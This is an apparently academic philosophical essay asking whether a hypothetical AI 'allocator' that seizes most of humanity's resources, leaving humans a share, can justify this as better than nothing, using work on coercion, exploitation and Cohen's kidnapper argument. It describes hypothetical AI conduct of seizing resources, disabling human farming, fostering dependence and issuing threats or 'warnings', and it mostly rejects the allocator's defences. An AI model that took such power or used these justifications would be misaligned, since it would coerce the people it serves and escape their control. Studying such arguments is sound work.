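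Stevens accepts the first condition but doubts the other two. If a man owes you a million dollars and says he will pay only if you do him a favour, he is threatening you even if you are too rich to need the money. An employer who tells an embezzler to stop stealing or lose her job is also making a threat, even though the demand is fair.

These details matter if the allocator already runs the farms. People would starve without its deliveries, so by Frankfurt's simple baseline, giving them 30 units in return for obedience is an offer. His extra conditions make it a threat, provided that it is unfair to demand obedience in exchange for food. The defender will say the demand is fair because the allocator now owns the farms and everything they grow. The two sides would then have to settle who owns the farms and the food before they could agree on whether the proposal is coercive.

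### Keeping someone from a better starting point

In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) asks whether employers coerce workers who must choose between a miserable job and starvation. He wanted to answer this without first settling what rights people have. If coercion always involved violating rights, socialists and free-marketeers would have to agree on everyone's rights before they could call a wage coercive, and by then the label would hardly matter. Zimmerman thinks coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom. Once a robber's victim sees the gun, he does what he most wants to do, but he did not want to have to choose between his money and his life.

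Zimmerman therefore keeps the predictive baseline and concedes that the slave-owner makes an offer. But he calls it a coercive offer, because the slave would strongly prefer a different starting point, one in which he is not a slave. Since almost everyone who receives an offer would rather have started somewhere better, Zimmerman adds two conditions:

- **Feasibility:** the better starting point is possible, given the technology, economy and history of the time.
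- **Prevention:** the proposer actively prevents the recipient from having it.

He states them formally only for wage offers, but guesses that they work more generally.

An example with two factories on an island shows how the prevention condition works. The owner of one kidnaps a man from the mainland, abandons him on the beach, and returns the next day to offer him a terrible job that will keep him from starving. The owner of the other factory, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, reaches him first and offers an equally terrible job. The man would gladly take either. Zimmerman says both owners exploit him, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper is keeping him from the better jobs on the mainland.

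The prevention can be less direct than kidnapping. Suppose someone removes the life-jacket from a boat, knowing that a man who can't swim is about to go out in it. When the boat capsizes, he offers to rescue the man in return for his life savings. Zimmerman counts this as coercive, although the rescuer didn't throw the man into the water. He also thinks a trader coerces the sick if he secretly buys up all the penicillin and then charges them an outrageous price. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's penicillin, charging the same price would be exploitation but not coercion.

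An AI system could do something like each of these. It might disable the machinery humans need to feed themselves, or buy up the energy supply before announcing its terms. If instead a drought ruined the farms and the system happened to own the only food, it would be like the lucky penicillin owner. It could still treat people terribly, but on Zimmerman's account it would not be coercing them.

Someone who is actively keeping people from a better starting point isn't excused by how much he would lose by giving it to them. A slave-owner would lose a great deal by freeing his slave, but freeing him is still feasible. A proposer's losses count only if he is merely failing to help. So an allocator that took 70 of the humans' 100 units can't escape Zimmerman's test by pointing out how much it would lose by returning them.

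Requiring the alternative to be feasible *when the offer is made* may be a weak point. Zimmerman suggests that early factory owners coerced workers if there were still villages to return to and the owners stopped them from going back. Once village life had gone, and before industrial socialism was possible, he thinks there might have been no better alternative outside capitalism. If so, the owners' offers would not have been coercive by that comparison. An allocator might hope to make its own offer non-coercive in the same way, by destroying human farming so thoroughly that nobody could go back to it.

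The allocator probably can't defend its offer by saying that the old situation can't be restored, at least if it could still return land and machines and teach people to use them. Someone who throws a man into the water and then demands his savings for a rescue can't undo the throw, but he can pull the man out for free. Zimmerman clearly counts his offer as coercive. The feasible alternative for humans could also be any arrangement in which they control 100 units' worth of resources, not only a return to the old farms.

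### Can rights be left out?

An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's paper sent him two cases to test whether an account of coercion can leave out rights. In the first, you scrimp to buy a car you need to earn a living. A thief takes it, then offers to give it back if you do something moderately unpleasant for him. In the second, you steal the car from a man who owns many. Years later he finds it, takes it back, and makes you the same offer.

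In both cases the other person took a car you badly wanted to keep. The important difference is that the car was yours in the first case and his in the second. Zimmerman admits he isn't sure what to say about the second case, and adds that we may have to give up a few intuitions if his theory is otherwise the best one. But it is hard to believe that an owner coerces a thief by setting terms for the use of his own car.

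Rights may also be affecting our judgment of another of Zimmerman's examples, about whether the proposer's intention matters. One prosecutor charges a suspect with heroin trafficking because he has a strong case, and only later thinks of offering a lesser charge in return for evidence against the suspect's accomplices. A second prosecutor has a weak case, but brings the same charge to frighten the suspect into a similar deal. Zimmerman thinks that only the second coerces the suspect, and that their intentions make the difference. But the first prosecutor also has evidence to justify the charge. If he had none, and brought the charge out of spite before thinking of the deal, it would be much harder to deny that the suspect was coerced.

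Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, gives a clearer pair of examples. A private pharmacist asks $50 for a medicine, a reasonable price that the patient can easily afford. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to give the medicine away free, demands the same $50 as a bribe. Both refuse to provide the medicine without payment, but only the second seems to coerce the patient, who had a right to get it free.

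Some examples support the other side too. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I'll shoot" may have every right to say it, but it still looks like coercion. Stevens notes that a blackmailer makes a threat whether he plans to reveal an affair, which he should keep to himself, or a crime, which he ought to report.

Garnett's solution is to distinguish two concepts of coercion. One identifies a serious wrong, and it depends on rights: roughly, people coerce you in this sense if they get you to do something by proposing to violate your rights. The other identifies something bad in a person's life, which Garnett calls subjection to a foreign will, and does not depend on rights. You suffer it when three conditions hold:

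1. You do something because you believe it is your only way to avoid an outcome that is bad enough.
2. Someone else has got you to do it, by helping to make that belief true, or by helping to give you the belief if it is false.
3. That person's reasons for getting you to do it are not simply the reasons that move you.

Garnett applies this to a desperately poor man who accepts $1,000 for a kidney, far below its market price, from a buyer who did not cause his poverty. The man isn't coerced in the first sense, because the buyer doesn't propose to violate any of his rights. But he is coerced in the second sense, because he has no bearable alternative and is serving the buyer's purposes. An offer of a million dollars would be much less exploitative, but he would be no less subject to the buyer's will.

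### An allocator that demands acquiescence

In the earlier example, the allocator offers humans 30 units if they accept its ownership of the rest, and nothing if they refuse. If humans expected to keep their 100 units, refusing leaves them far worse off than they expected, so the proposal is a threat under Nozick's test. If the allocator had already been seizing everything, region by region, they would have expected to keep nothing. The proposal is still a threat under the test if they had a right to their resources, because they would prefer the baseline in which the allocator respects that right.

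If the defender denies that humans had any such right, the proposal may count as an offer, but it would still meet Zimmerman's two conditions for a coercive one. Humans would strongly prefer to start from 100 units, which is feasible because they recently had 100, and the allocator is preventing them from doing so. Garnett's conditions for subjection also hold, unless humans happen to share the allocator's purposes.

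The proposal also needs to put enough pressure on people. Someone who says "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" isn't coercing anyone. Zimmerman writes the requirement as

u(comply) − u(refuse) ≥ n,

where u measures how good each outcome is for the recipient and n is some threshold. He doesn't think n can be set precisely. He is unsure, for example, whether it would be coercive to demand $199 by threatening to throw ink on a $200 blazer. But if refusing means having nothing to live on, the gap is large enough by any sensible standard.

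The gap also grows with the share. If humans give up the same amount by acquiescing in either case, they have more reason to acquiesce when the allocator offers 200 units than when it offers 30. This fits Garnett's point about the million-dollar kidney, that better terms make a deal less exploitative but no easier to refuse.

So the claim that humans would otherwise have nothing does little to justify this allocator's offer. A robber doesn't excuse his threat by saying truthfully that his victim would have died if she had kept her wallet, because that only describes the threat. The more certain it is that the allocator would take everything from people who refuse, the more effective its threat is.

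Nor does it help to show that humans ended up better off. Garnett describes a prisoner who has spent so long in jail that she is terrified of leaving. During a riot another prisoner threatens to beat her up unless she escapes, so she does. She now has far more options than she had in her cell, but he still coerced her. An allocator that forced humans to accept 200 units in place of their 100 would also be coercing them. (Whether a deal that benefits someone can still be *wrong* is a separate question.)

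### An allocator that grants the share unconditionally

Suppose instead that the allocator takes 70 units and leaves 30 without asking for anything. Humans keep the 30 whether they obey the allocator, ignore it or protest, so they have no proposal to accept or refuse. Nozick's and Frankfurt's tests compare the results of complying and refusing, and Zimmerman's account starts from an offer, so we can't use any of them to judge whether this allocator has treated humans acceptably.

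An allocator that made no threat may still have coerced humans. Some philosophers, including Anderson (2010) in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, count direct force as coercion, along with threats. On this view, if the allocator used force to stop humans from keeping the 70 units, it coerced them, even if it freely left them the other 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says of Zimmerman's island that if anything there is coercive, it is whatever keeps the man from getting something better, not the job offer. Humans can likewise object to the taking without showing that leaving them a share was a threat.

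On Garnett's account, if you are in terrible pain and a friend gives you a painkiller to relieve it, you are not subject to a foreign will, even though you have little choice but to take it, because you both want the same thing. If the pill is a new drug that the friend also wants to test on you, you are subject to a foreign will as far as the testing goes. An allocator that left humans 30 units purely so that they could live well would be like the first friend. If it left the 30 units partly so that people would settle where it could study them, it would be more like the second.

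An allocator that asks for nothing can still control how people behave. Garnett mentions a violent husband who is so self-absorbed that he doesn't notice his wife arranging her life around his temper. He doesn't intend this, but she is still subject to his will. Humans who knew that the allocator could take back their 30 units might likewise stop criticising it, or give up plans it might dislike, even if it never asked them to. If they would keep the 30 units whatever they did, it would help to give them a way to be sure of this.

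### An allocator that only warns

The third allocator says that humans will lose everything if they keep sabotaging its power stations, and insists that this is a warning and not a threat. Nozick recognised the distinction. *Coercion* (2026), a handout on his paper from the same course as the one on Frankfurt, explains it with an employer who announces that the factory will close if workers vote for a union:

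- If the employer would rather stay open but commits to closing in order to influence the vote, the announcement is a threat.
- If the employer would truly prefer to close after a union victory, and says so only to inform the workers, it is a warning.
- If the employer would truly prefer to close but makes the announcement in order to influence the vote, the case is disputed.

Nozick holds that a person making a threat decides to bring about the bad consequence at least partly because it makes the other person's choice less attractive. A teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail may hope to frighten him into working. On Nozick's view this is a warning rather than a threat, because the teacher would fail him for bad work anyway.

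The allocator is therefore giving a warning if sabotage would make humans more trouble than they were worth and it would remove them for that reason alone. It is making a threat if it would rather leave even rebellious humans their 30 units but has committed to seizing those units as a deterrent. So a system with less concern for humans has a better claim to be giving a warning, because it needs no further reason to take everything. Norcross found something similar with harm, where a more malevolent agent can count more of its cruel acts as benefits.

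But someone who gives a warning may still be at fault. Garnett contrasts merely telling someone that a bridge is unsafe with telling them so after sabotaging it to make them take another route. If the allocator made humans dependent on it so that they would have to obey, its warning against disobeying is like the saboteur's. The comparison is weaker if they became dependent as a side effect of some other project. Even then, the allocator would be warning them about its own future conduct, and it could make the outcome better for them by changing its plans.

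A system might also say only, "We could have left you with nothing, and we would have." Humans would be sensible to treat this as a threat, even though it sounds like a report about the past, if the system still has the power to leave them with nothing.

### Power that lasts beyond the deal

Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, thinks philosophers since Nozick have focused too much on the victim's baseline and too little on the coercer. Their accounts treat the coercer rather like a natural disaster, which presents someone with a terrible choice and then plays no further part. Real coercers choose their targets, look for weaknesses, and change their demands when it suits them. Giving in may also make a coercer stronger the next time.

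Suppose humans accept 30 units and, as part of the deal, give up whatever they could have used to resist. The next year the allocator offers 20, and the year after that 10. If we consider each proposal separately, humans gain by accepting, because the alternative is nothing. Anderson's approach draws attention instead to the power that lets the allocator keep making proposals, and to the first deal, which made that power harder to resist.

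It also helps explain why anyone would believe the threat. Once a threat has failed, the threatener usually loses something by carrying it out and gains little except a reputation for following through. In Thompson's model, a system gets more by taxing people than by seizing everything, so it would lose a lot by taking everything from people who refused. Humans might therefore decide that it was bluffing. Anderson replies that a much more powerful side may lose so little by carrying out a threat that the other side would be unwise to find out whether it is bluffing.

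Joan McGregor, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, also looks at power, but doesn't require the stronger party to have caused the weaker party's predicament. On her view, the stronger party coerces a weaker party that depends on it if it can influence whether the weaker party suffers some serious evil and takes advantage of this. That would include the system that happened to own the only food after a drought, which on Zimmerman's account exploits people but doesn't coerce them. Joel Feinberg similarly thinks a millionaire coerces a mother if he offers to pay for her child's life-saving treatment on condition that she sleeps with him. He didn't make the child ill or the mother poor, but she can refuse only by letting her child die.

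## Can giving humans a share be wrong if it is better for them than nothing?

Humans who keep 30 units are better off than humans who keep none, even if the allocator threatened them into accepting. So someone defending the allocator can ask how leaving humans something could be wrong if leaving them nothing would have been all right. Philosophers have argued about a similar question since the 1990s, mostly about sweatshops.

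Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, gives the example of two American electronics firms. Apple uses sweatshops in China, and people condemn it for the wages it pays. Mapple uses automated factories in California, and people praise it for keeping production at home. But Mapple does nothing for poor workers in China, while Apple gives some of them jobs they prefer to their other options. It is therefore hard to see how Apple acts wrongly if Mapple does not.

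The nonworseness claim turns this into a general rule: a voluntary deal that benefits both sides and hurts no third party can't be morally worse than making no deal. The name comes from Alan Wertheimer, who discussed the claim but rejected it. Faraci, in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, quotes his original statement of it, in which someone accused of making an unfair deal replies roughly as follows:

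1. I had a right not to deal with you at all.
2. You are better off with this deal than with no deal, so making it was no worse than refusing.
3. So making it can't have been seriously wrong.

Matt Zwolinski, the best-known defender of this reasoning, argues in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* that a worker's choice to take a sweatshop job matters morally, because it is her own and because it shows what she prefers. Most people who criticise her employer have done nothing for her. To condemn the employer and not themselves, they need a rule that you owe people more once you start dealing with them. Zwolinski later argued that such a rule would be unfair to the employer, who is already doing more than morality requires.

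### Saving one child when you could save two

Joe Horton has described two puzzles about helping people badly, which Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, sets out step by step. In the exploitation problem, Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his eyesight. You offer him the money if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, without breaks. Bob would much rather do this than lose his sight. Four claims about the case all look plausible:

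- It is wrong to exploit Bob.
- It is permissible to keep your $1,000.
- It is not true that you ought to keep the money rather than exploit Bob.
- If one option is wrong and another is permissible, you ought to take the permissible one rather than the wrong one.

These claims can't all be true. If exploiting Bob is wrong and keeping the money is permissible, the last claim implies that you ought to keep the money, even though this is worse for Bob.

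The all-or-nothing problem has the same structure. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can hold open a small escape route, which will save one child, or a bigger one, which will save both. Either will crush both your arms. Surely you may refuse to lose your arms. It seems wrong to save only one child, since saving the other as well would not injure you any further. But it would be odd to conclude that you should save nobody rather than one.

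Horton answers the two puzzles separately. He argues that you must save both children if you are willing to lose your arms. In Bob's case, he denies that you may keep the money. Bob's labour is worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could pay him the same amount for much easier work and still break even. Horton thinks it is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm when you can do so without making anyone worse off or violating any other moral constraint, so he concludes that exploiting Bob and ignoring him are both wrong.

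Muñoz objects that breaking even isn't always possible. Perhaps you can only keep the money, exploit Bob or give him the money outright. Giving it away would cost you $1,000, so you don't have to do it, and the puzzle remains in such cases.

Muñoz's answer covers both cases and rejects the last of the four claims. Whether an act is permissible depends partly on the moral reasons for it and partly on what Muñoz calls prerogatives, which are permissions to avoid personal sacrifices. You have a prerogative to keep your arms, so you may save nobody. But you would lose your arms whether you saved one child or two, so you have no prerogative to save only one. Saving one can therefore be wrong even though saving nobody would be no better. Similarly, a right to refuse to deal with Bob doesn't include a right to exploit him.

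This shows that the verdicts are consistent, but it doesn't explain why exploiting Bob is wrong. Muñoz admits that if you gave Bob the money, you would also lose the benefit of his labour, so one might ask why you don't have a prerogative to profit from him.

An allocator could face a choice similar to the one about the children. Suppose its main sacrifice in leaving humans anything is a gap in its solar collectors, and the gap is the same size whether humans keep 30 units or 100. Even if the allocator could permissibly refuse to leave a gap, leaving one and then keeping the other 70 units would be hard to justify, because giving them up would require no further sacrifice.

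### What people owe each other once they deal

Faraci thinks that the employer's real fault is unfairness. He imagines an owner who pays a worker a small fraction of the profits from the worker's labour, too little to live on, though the owner could easily pay more. Three rules together imply that this is wrong, without implying that the owner had to hire anyone:

- Helping people is good but optional.
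- You must share gains fairly if you permissibly can.
- Nobody may force you to do what you have a right not to do.

The owner could hire the worker and pay fairly, so an unfair wage breaks the second rule. Outsiders may not force the owner to hire anyone, and if their only other option is to drive the owner away, the worker loses the job. So they should probably leave the arrangement alone, but that doesn't mean the owner is acting rightly. Similarly, if any attempt to help humans would provoke the allocator into taking everything, a rescuer should hold back, but the allocator would get no moral credit for that.

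Faraci also answers Zwolinski's worry about penalising generosity. It would be bizarre to say that people needn't give to charity but must give 10 percent of their income if they give anything. That rule would demand more help from people merely because they had started to help. The owner's case differs because the owner and the worker produce something together, and the owner keeps too much of it.

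Kates makes a similar point with cakes. If A bakes a cake alone and offers B a slice, B can't complain that the slice is small. But if A supplies the oven and ingredients and B bakes the cake, it belongs to both of them, and A has no right to decide B's share alone. Kates thinks that sweatshop defenders treat wages like slices of the cake that A baked alone. Fairness requires dividing what people make together in proportion to their claims on it, and a worker has a claim because she helped to make it, though this doesn't settle how strong her claim is.

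Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, describes a paradox that still troubles critics of unfair deals. Suppose an unfair deal is morally better than no deal because it helps someone. If anything better than a permissible option is also permissible, the unfair deal can be wrong only if refusing to deal is wrong too. But hardly anyone thinks we must accept every deal that would benefit both sides.

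Ferguson had earlier proposed weakening the nonworseness claim, a solution Faraci discusses. On the weaker version, when beneficial deals are possible, at least one of them must be better than no deal, but it needn't be the unfair one. Ferguson also objected that views like Faraci's sometimes require us to bring about less good. Faraci replies that this objection assumes what it needs to prove, that only good outcomes matter, when acting fairly might matter in its own right.

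### When people agree to an unfair deal

In the 2024 paper, Ferguson accepts that unfair deals are wrong, other things being equal, but argues that valid consent removes the wrong. He had an old smartwatch worth about $75 and thought of selling it to a neighbour for $20, but gave it to her instead. If he may give the watch away or sell it for $75, it is hard to see why he couldn't validly agree to take $20. He thinks the same is true of labour.

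Faraci gives a useful counterexample. If I owe you $100 and offer you $50, you may accept because you have no way to make me pay the rest, but I still owe you the other $50. The allocator's case is more like this debt than like the watch. Settling for 30 of their 100 units does not end the humans' claim to the other 70.

Ferguson could agree about the allocator, because he doesn't count every agreement as valid. He thinks fraud, some kinds of pressure, and coercion undermine consent, and he uses a sense of coercion that depends on what people have a right to do. He borrows a case in which someone finds a woman in a pit and could rescue her without losing anything, but demands an exploitative price. Leaving her there would be wrong, so the threat to leave her is coercive and her agreement doesn't count. The rescuer who charges her does better than one who silently walks away and lets her die,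 but still wrongs her.

### Why taking everything has to be permissible

The employer's defence starts from a right not to hire anyone. To borrow the defence, the allocator's defender has to argue like this:

1. Taking everything would have been permissible.
2. Leaving humans 30 units is no worse than taking everything.
3. If one option is permissible, any option that is no worse is permissible too.
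4. So leaving humans 30 units is permissible.

Muñoz and Faraci would reject line 3. But someone who accepts it must still establish line 1, which is much harder in the allocator's case than in the employer's. An employer who makes no deal leaves the worker with whatever she already had, and an allocator that had nothing to do with humans would likewise leave them their 100 units. "Giving them nothing" here means taking everything they own, which an employer who refuses to hire someone does not do.

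If taking everything would have been wrong, showing that 30 units is better for humans than nothing doesn't justify leaving them only 30. The woman in the pit is better off paying than dying, but it is still wrong to demand payment from her.

The allocator is more like an employer if humans already depend on it for food, because it could then leave them with nothing merely by stopping its deliveries. But that would probably be wrong too. Horton's principle requires people to prevent serious harm when they can do so without any sacrifice, and on Redwood Research's estimate sparing humans would require almost no sacrifice from the system. It is hard to believe that avoiding so small a sacrifice would justify letting everyone starve. Ferguson notes that some libertarians deny any duty to rescue people. Even they would have to ask how humans came to depend on the allocator, since it would owe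 them more than a stranger would if it had taken their farms.

### A lesser harm in place of a greater one

The defender could try a principle from Frances Kamm, who argues that an act which would normally be wrong can become permissible when it replaces something worse that the agent may do. Pummer (2022), in *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility*, explains it with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people:

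| What you can do | The usual verdict |
|---|---|
| Turn the trolley, which kills a bystander | permissible |
| Throw the bystander at the trolley, which stops it and paralyses him | wrong |
| Either of these | you may throw him, but not turn the trolley |

Throwing the bystander is normally wrong because it uses his body as a means of saving the five, whereas turning the trolley kills him as a side effect. But if you may save the five by turning the trolley and killing him, it seems you may instead save them by throwing him, which would only paralyse him. Turning the trolley then becomes wrong, because it would do him more harm for the same good. Kamm calls throwing him "secondarily permissible".

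The allocator's argument might succeed in the following case. A flood is about to drown a city. Suppose that an AI system could permissibly save the city by diverting the water across an evacuated farming region, which would destroy all 100 units of the farmers' resources. The system instead seizes 70 units and uses them to build a barrier. The barrier saves the city as well as the diversion would have, and leaves the farmers 30 units that they would otherwise have lost. "You would have had nothing" is then a serious defence, even if seizing the farmers' property would have been wrong had it been the only way to save the city.

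Philosophers disagree about how far Kamm's principle extends. Pummer thinks it matters whether the bystander gives "contrastive consent", such as "Don't harm me, but if you're going to, throw me rather than turn the trolley." Pummer compares this to telling someone not to enter your house, but to take their shoes off if they do. If the bystander refuses this consent, Pummer thinks throwing him stays wrong. Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, replies that people hardly ever talk like this, and that you may throw the bystander as long as he doesn't prefer that you turn the trolley. *Against substitutive harm* rejects the principle altogether, denying that people harmed in this way end up no worse off than they would otherwise permissibly have been.

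Neither Pummer's version nor Graham's justifies the lesser of two harms when both are wrong. Pummer imagines a killer choosing whether to freeze or burn you to death for no good reason. If you say you would rather freeze, the killer ought to choose freezing, but still has no right to kill you. Graham describes two buttons that would each save someone from a broken toe. One button kills an innocent person and the other paralyses a different innocent person. Pressing the second is less bad, but you may not press either.

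An allocator that takes 70 units for its own projects, when it could have taken 100, is like the killer. Humans can beg it to take 70 rather than 100 without giving it permission to take any. In the flood, saving the city might have justified the greater loss, and the allocator needs a comparable reason why taking everything would have been permissible.

Pummer suggests a further condition. If you would have left the bystander unharmed had you not thrown him, his preference for being thrown over being run down doesn't make it permissible to throw him, even if you could have turned the trolley. Kamm's extended version of the principle is looser and relies on what the agent could do. Under Pummer's condition, the system in the flood would have to show both that it would otherwise have diverted the water and that it could permissibly have done so.

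### What a utilitarian allocator could say

A simple utilitarian, who requires every act to maximise well-being, might say that taking everything was permissible. Suppose that each unit of resources produces 1 point of well-being when a human uses it and 1,000 points when a super-beneficiary does. Leaving 30 units with humans then sacrifices

30 × (1,000 − 1) = 29,970 points.

If nothing else affects total well-being, the utilitarian allocator should take everything, and leaving humans 30 units is a mistake. But desperate humans might fight back and destroy more than the system would gain. If leaving them 30 units therefore produces the most well-being, it is right for that reason, and taking everything would have been wrong. In either case, the allocator does not justify leaving the 30 units by pointing out that it could permissibly have taken them.

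Less demanding versions of utilitarianism require only that an act be good enough. Faraci sketches a related theory, in which an act is permissible if it produces more expected value than inaction. An allocator that applied this test to well-being might find that taking everything and leaving humans 30 units both passed. But leaving 30 units would pass because it produced more well-being than leaving humans alone, regardless of how much taking everything would have produced.

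A utilitarian AI of this sort thinks harm is bad but recognises no separate rule against harming people for a greater good. It therefore doesn't have to show that it didn't harm humans, only that its division does enough good overall. Shulman and Bostrom try to show this for their own division.

The AI system might still offer the defence to people who aren't utilitarians, to try to reassure them. They would want to know why it was entitled to take everything. If it could persuade them that maximising well-being gave it that right, they would already accept its reasons for the actual division, so it would no longer need the defence.

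### Resources that nobody owns

The allocator has a better case if it hasn't taken anything from anyone. Suppose it leaves humans their 100 units on Earth and sends probes to distant star systems, where it gains control of another 1,000,000 units. It gives humans 1,000 of these, so they have 1,100 units instead of the 100 they would have had if it had kept everything it found. The allocator can truthfully say "You could have had none of this," and keeping all of it would not have taken anything humans already had.

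The comparison with baking a cake alone now looks much better for the allocator, because humans didn't produce distant stars. Kates applies the same reasoning to a shop that raises the price of water after a disaster. He doubts that the customers have the kind of claim that would make the price exploitative, since they didn't help to produce the water. The government might still have a duty to keep water affordable.

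But Kates assumes that the baker didn't steal the ingredients. If the allocator built its probes from 70 units that it took from humans, they can object to the theft. Even if it stole nothing, humans may have helped to build it, and could claim part of what it produces for the same reason that the second baker can claim part of the cake. They could also say that they would eventually have reached some of those star systems themselves, so the probes deprive them of something.

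Suppose none of this applies, so the system paid for everything it used and humans would never have reached the resources themselves. Any remaining complaint has to be about fair division. Faraci's duty of fairness covers gains that people create by dealing with each other, but it doesn't obviously extend to what one side finds alone. Humans would have to argue that everyone has some claim to resources nobody made. Imagine several sailors shipwrecked on an island with one spring. The first to wake claims it and offers the rest a cup of water a day. The others have a strong complaint even though none of them owned the spring.

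Someone who thinks that whoever arrives first may keep everything will reject this complaint, at least when the latecomers can live without the resources. On that view, the allocator was entitled to keep all 1,000,000 units, and the 1,000 it gave humans are a gift. The allocator's argument is probably strongest in this case, because a reasonable person could think it had a right to keep everything.

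If everyone does have a claim, digital minds might have claims too, so humans can't simply demand half. With 8 billion humans and 72 billion digital minds, an equal division per head gives humans 10 percent, or 100,000 units, a hundred times what the allocator offered. But if the allocator first made enough copies to bring the number of digital minds to 8 trillion, the human share would fall to about 0.1 percent, roughly the 1,000 units it offered. A fair rule for dividing unowned resources would therefore also have to specify whether an allocator can enlarge its side's share by creating more claimants.

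## May an agent treat its own choice as a fixed fact?

An allocator could admit that it had no right to take everything and still argue that humans should compare their 30 units with nothing, because it would have taken everything. We often reason this way about other people's behaviour, but it is less clear that anyone may do so about their own.

### The kidnapper's argument

Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, imagines a kidnapper who makes roughly this argument to a child's parents:

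1. Children should be with their parents.
2. You won't get your child back unless you pay me.
3. So you should pay me.

Zimmerman's kidnapper wanted a worker, while this one wants a ransom. If a friend of the parents said the same thing with "him" in place of "me", it could be good advice. Paying has drawbacks, such as encouraging other kidnappers, but Cohen thinks it is often justified because so much is at stake.

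The premises are just as true when the kidnapper states them, and the conclusion follows just as well. But premise 2 is true only because he makes it true. The parents could ask their friend how she knows that he will keep the child, but they can ask the kidnapper himself why he will, and he has no decent answer. Cohen adds that the kidnapper's main wrong is holding the child, not stating the argument, which may even help the parents by telling them how to get their child back.

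So the same argument can guide the parents and discredit the kidnapper. The parents can't control whether he releases the child without payment, so they have to treat his refusal as a fact when deciding what to do. He doesn't have to, because he could let the child go.

### Asking the speaker to justify the premise

Cohen used the kidnapper to examine an argument about tax. In 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60 percent to 40. The argument for keeping the cut was that inequality is justified if it makes the worst-off people better off, and that talented people would work less at 60 percent, which would hurt the poor. Cohen accepted the prediction for the sake of argument, but asked whether talented people would be justified in working less. If they wouldn't be, the tax cut lacks what he called a comprehensive justification, which requires that any behaviour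 an argument relies on is justified too. The cut might still be sensible policy, just as paying a ransom might be.

Cohen checks for this with an interpersonal test. We imagine any member of society making the argument to any other, and ask whether it would still justify the policy. The argument fails if some speaker would be asked for a justification they couldn't give. In one of his examples, British academics want higher pay and might emigrate to get it. They tend to say "Academics will go abroad", because saying "We'll go abroad" would invite the question of whether they should.

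The allocator's defender also tends to speak impersonally, saying that humans would otherwise have had nothing. If the allocator speaks for itself, the argument becomes:

1. You are better off with 30 units than with none.
2. If I hadn't left you 30, I would have left you none.
3. So you have no complaint about my leaving you 30.

Humans can now ask why the allocator would have left them none. If it answers "Because I wanted the resources," it explains premise 2 but doesn't justify it. The allocator also can't say that leaving only 30 was necessary to save humans from something worse, since the allocator itself would have done the worse thing. Cohen's rich people have the same difficulty when they say that inequality is necessary to help the poor, because their own choices make it necessary.

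If one side may treat its own intentions as fixed, so may the other. Cohen imagines the generals in Moscow telling the leaders of Lithuania's independence movement that bloodshed is bad, that the army will cause it if they persist, and that they should therefore give up. The Lithuanians could reply that they will persist even if the army intervenes, so the generals should avoid bloodshed by staying at home. Humans could likewise tell the allocator that they will wreck its power stations if it takes their resources, so it should leave them alone. Since each side can argue this way that the other should back down, we have to choose between the arguments by asking whose intentions are justified, the question both sides were trying to avoid.

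The allocator could refuse to answer. Cohen says that people who think they owe others no answer have left the *justificatory community*, a group whose members expect each other to justify behaviour of this kind. They are asking us to treat them like Martians, whose behaviour we prepare for without expecting reasons. Cohen's test doesn't show that humans and AI systems ought to belong to one such community, and he leaves open how far any community should extend. But an allocator that rejects the question has stopped trying to justify itself to humans, which was the purpose of the argument.

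### Are talented workers like kidnappers?

Holbo's *Justice For We But Not For Me!* (2009) considers a libertarian complaint that Cohen treats people's labour as a hostage. The complaint has some force, because a kidnapper withholds a child who belongs with her parents, while someone who goes home at five instead of six withholds only her own effort, which she may be entitled to do.

Cohen allows for this reply. He says his objection no longer applies if the rich add that they deserve their pay or are entitled to whatever the market will give them. He doesn't believe these claims, but he doesn't say that they fail his test. He is criticising people who defend inequality only by its benefits to the poor, and who think it an advantage of their defence that it needs no controversial claims about who deserves what.

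The allocator could likewise pass the test if it was entitled to everything, as it might be with the star systems that nobody owned. The 100 units that humans already held are more like the child. Even with the stars, the entitlement would justify the split, and "I would have taken it all" would add only that the allocator meant to use its rights.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler raised two other objections that could help the allocator. One is that everyone has a right to favour their own interests to some extent. Cohen agrees, and accepts high pay for an overworked surgeon whose life would be miserable without it. But he doubts that such a modest right could justify the gap between rich and poor in Britain. An allocator with interests of its own might similarly defend taking the few units it needed to keep running. Taking 70 units for expansion is harder to defend this way, especially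 if it could expand almost as fast without them.

Scheffler's other objection is that people may be *unable* to work as hard for less. Some runners reach their best times only when they have someone to race, and can't match that effort just by deciding to. If high pay works like this, the rich aren't choosing to work less when they are paid less. Cohen replies that people are mostly unable to do so because they are used to high pay or believe they have a right to it. Habits can change, at least across a whole society, and people who have promised not to rely on entitlement can't appeal to their belief in it. He admits that he hasn't ruled out deeper limits on human motivation. An AI system might well have such limits, depending on how its developers built it.

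A reader of Holbo's post pointed out that people can also predict their own failings with regret. A smoker might oppose a cut in cigarette taxes because she knows she would smoke more. Nobody thinks worse of her for saying so, although her own choices would make the prediction true. So predicting one's own bad choices isn't suspect in itself. But she uses her prediction to argue for keeping a tax that restrains her and costs her money, whereas the allocator uses its prediction to argue that humans shouldn't complain about the 70 units it took.

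### Predicting a choice and making it

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes predicting from deciding. You might conclude that you will lose a match because your opponent is better, or because you have decided to lose on purpose. You expect to lose in both cases, but in the first you used evidence about what is likely to answer whether you *will* lose, while in the second you used reasons in favour of losing to answer whether *to* lose.

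An agent still has to decide what to do, however good its evidence about what it will do. In one of Hieronymi's examples, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts, and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but this belief won't get you walking. For you to walk intentionally, they must also make you decide to, and you will decide by thinking about what is good about a walk.

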